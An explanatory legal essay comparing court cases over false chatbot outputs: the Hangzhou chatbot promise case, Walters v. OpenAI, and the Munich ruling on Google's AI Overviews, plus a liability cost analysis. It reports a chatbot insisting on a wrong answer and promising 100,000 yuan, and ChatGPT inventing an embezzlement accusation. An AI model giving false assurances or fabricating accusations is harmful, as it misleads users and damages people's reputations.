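In June 2025 a user in China asked a chatbot about university admissions and got the wrong address for a campus. The chatbot stood by its answer, promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and invited the user to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court, which the user did. Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, reports that the court dismissed the claim in January 2026 and that neither side appealed. Song and Wang, writing on China Law Insight, date the ruling to December 2025. The court may have ruled in December and announced the decision in January, but neither account confirms this.

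In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl repeatedly asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT generated a false claim that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled the group's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia (*Walters v. OpenAI*). On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial (ABA Journal).

In the Munich case, Google's overview began by answering "Yes" to the suggestion of a scam. It connected the publishers to unrelated companies with a bad reputation, accused the publishers of luring customers into subscriptions, and advised readers what to do about it. None of the linked pages made that connection, and the first page listed did not mention the publishers. The court ordered Google to stop making most of the claims.

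| | Hangzhou | Walters | Munich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sued | The user | The person in the false answer | The companies in the false answer |
| What they asked for | Compensation | Compensation | An order against repeating the claims |
| Whose statement it was | The chatbot's promise did not bind the provider | The judge applied a publisher's standard of care to OpenAI | Google's own |
| Care owed | Reasonable care, which the provider had taken | Reasonable care; Walters did not show a breach | The order did not depend on fault |
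| Value of a warning | Evidence of reasonable care | A reason why the reader would not take the answer as fact | Readers' ability to check was no excuse |
| Harm | A wrong address; the result turned on care | Walters conceded that he had no actual losses | Damage to the companies' reputation |

### Whose statement and how much care

The Chinese and German rulings on whether a provider is responsible for its model's words don't necessarily conflict, because one concerned a promise and the other an accusation. A promise to pay binds a company only if the company, or someone acting for it, meant to make it. The Hangzhou court held that an AI system can't be a company's agent, so its promise was not the provider's. An accusation can damage a firm even if nobody meant to make it. The Munich court attributed the accusation to Google because the overview used its own words and structure, made claims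 that appeared in none of its sources, and came from a system that only Google could control.

The Hangzhou court treated the chatbot as a service, not a product, so the provider was liable only if it was at fault. The provider was not at fault, because it had reminded users that answers could be inaccurate and had used common technical measures to improve accuracy. Liang gives retrieval as an example of a reasonable safeguard, and lists filtering and procedures for removing content among the controls that have helped providers defend against such claims.

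Under Georgia law, Walters had to show what a reasonable publisher would have done and that OpenAI had done less. He offered no evidence of either. OpenAI's expert called its efforts to avoid errors "industry-leading", and Walters did not dispute it. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, criticizes this test because a company as large as OpenAI in effect sets the industry standard and will probably always meet it, while smaller companies may not.

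The Munich court didn't need to find Google at fault, because German law lets a court order whoever causes this kind of harm to stop. The judges were willing to consider that a provider might have to check a statement only after someone complains, but the publishers had complained, and Google still had not compared the overview with its sources. The judges also rejected Google's view that it had to act only on obvious violations. The publishers could not sue the websites, which had never made the false claims, so they would have had nobody to sue if Google could ignore anything that took some work to check.

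The court also required Google to provide evidence that accusations damaging to a reputation were true, and customer reviews by unknown people weren't enough. The publishers lost over Google's statement that they worked with a debt-collection company, because the court didn't consider it damaging enough to make Google prove it and the publishers had not shown it to be false.

### What the warnings were worth

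A false statement is defamatory in Georgia only if a reasonable reader would take it as stating facts. The judge thought that a reader in Riehl's position would not, partly because ChatGPT had shown him repeated disclaimers. But Riehl had reasons to doubt the answer besides the disclaimers. ChatGPT had responded that it could not open the link he gave it and had no information from the period of the lawsuit, as AEI notes. He also knew from experience that it made things up. He didn't believe the answer and established within 90 minutes that it was false.

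The ruling therefore doesn't establish that the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" would defeat a claim by itself. The person accused would have a much stronger case if a reader had seen only that warning, believed the accusation and cancelled a contract. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, also stresses that the judge gave three reasons, each enough for OpenAI to win: the answer did not communicate a fact, OpenAI was not at fault, and Walters could not show recoverable damages.

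Google told the Munich court that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court responded by citing press law, under which a newspaper is responsible for a false headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article corrects it, because many people read only the headline. The overview also made complete sense by itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that if readers had to check every link, the overview would lose much of the usefulness that Google claimed for it.

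In the experiments on warnings and source links, many people never opened a source, which fits the Munich court's view of ordinary readers better than Google's. The Georgia case involved an unusually sceptical reader.

None of these rulings binds a British court, but they suggest that the notice could help the council. If a resident misses a deadline because of a wrong answer, the notice is evidence that the council told her to check. The same notice, or one like those the Italian authority accepted, doesn't protect the owner of Tarn Roofing, because he can't check an answer he never sees.

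### Why the results differ

Walters lost because the only known reader of the false answer had seen the warnings and disbelieved it, whereas Google's overview was open to anyone who typed the search. Who suffered the harm doesn't explain all the results. The Hangzhou claimant was a user who had received warnings and the publishers were outsiders who hadn't, but Walters was an outsider too.

The remedies the claimants sought explain more of the difference in outcomes. Walters and the Chinese user wanted money for something that had already happened, so they had to show fault. Walters also had no losses to compensate, and he couldn't claim punitive damages because he had not first asked OpenAI for a retraction. The publishers wanted Google to stop, so they had to show that the claims were unlawful and might return, but not that Google had been careless or how many sales they had lost. If they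 had asked for compensation, they might have had a much harder case, because a claim for damages in Germany normally requires fault too.

The false text had already gone by the time of the judgment, so the risk of repetition was important. Google argued that a machine-learning update had removed the text and an order was unnecessary. The court disagreed because Google could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the claims again and had not signed a binding promise to pay a penalty if they did. Each breach of the order can now cost Google up to €250,000. For a provider under such an order, 300 test answers without an error give little assurance, and a filter on the specific claims is close to essential.

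The Munich order is interim, and other courts may not follow it. Google announced an appeal in June, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026), but there seems to be no decision yet. PPC Land reports that a Frankfurt court accepted in September 2025 that Google could be liable for a false overview, but found that the one in dispute wasn't false when read in full. In the United States, the solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google in March 2025 over a made-up lawsuit against the company. A claimant that can show lost business would test American law better than Walters did.

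### Would strict liability deter useful services?

Under strict liability, a provider pays for the harm its false answers cause, however careful it was. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT, knowing it would hallucinate. The judge replied that on this view a company "could not operate a large language model like ChatGPT at all" without facing liability for every error. Nobody can yet eliminate hallucinations, so more care would not remove the risk of liability, and a provider might withdraw a service that helps millions of people.

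Critics of this argument reply that if a warning is enough to avoid liability, the people harmed bear the loss. Some invented figures show how far each side is right. Suppose a free chatbot makes 20 damaging false statements about people and firms each year, and each costs its victim £5,000, for a total of £100,000. A checking system would cost £60,000 a year and prevent 15 of these statements.

| | No checking | Checking |
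|---|---|---|
| Harm to victims | £100,000 | £25,000 |
| Cost of checking | £0 | £60,000 |
| Total cost to everyone | £100,000 | £85,000 |
| Provider's cost if a warning protects it | £0 | £60,000 |
| Provider's cost under strict liability | £100,000 | £85,000 |

Checking is worth its cost, but a provider would lose £60,000 by checking if a warning protected it from liability. Under strict liability, checking would save the provider £15,000, so it would check.

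Now suppose the chatbot earns its provider only £50,000 a year, although its users would pay £1 million for it if they had to. Under strict liability the provider would lose £35,000 a year and might close the service. If it did, users would lose far more than victims would gain. This is the strongest case against strict liability. It is weaker if the provider can charge users a small fee, buy insurance or decline questions about named people, who bear most of the harm in this example. Google told the Munich court that liability would make AI in search impossible, but offered no evidence. The judges pointed out that people can search without overviews.

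Checking every answer may also be harder than the Munich judges assumed. They thought Google could compare each overview with its sources. *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (The Decoder, 2026) describes an analysis by the company Oumi, which found that 91% of overviews using Gemini 3 were correct, but that the linked sources did not support 56% of those correct answers. If Google withheld every unsupported overview, it would lose about 51 correct answers per 100 overviews. Comparing one disputed claim with its sources after a complaint is far easier, and a person could have done it for the publishers in an afternoon.

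A duty that starts with a complaint therefore looks like a reasonable minimum, as long as it covers claims that take some work to check. It doesn't threaten a useful service, because its cost grows with the number of complaints, not the number of answers. But it doesn't address harm done before the complaint, or help people who never learn what a chatbot has told others about them. For those cases, courts would have to award compensation where the provider had skipped precautions that were worth their cost, and a test based on usual industry practice may not detect such failures.

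A provider can prepare for either rule by keeping good records. Liang recommends incident logs, dated versions of warnings and documented procedures for removing content. In the Tarn Roofing case, the council should be able to show when the owner complained, when it blocked the claim, what had caused the error and how many test answers it has checked since. The council should also keep the original answer, because without it neither side can prove what the assistant told the owner's customer.
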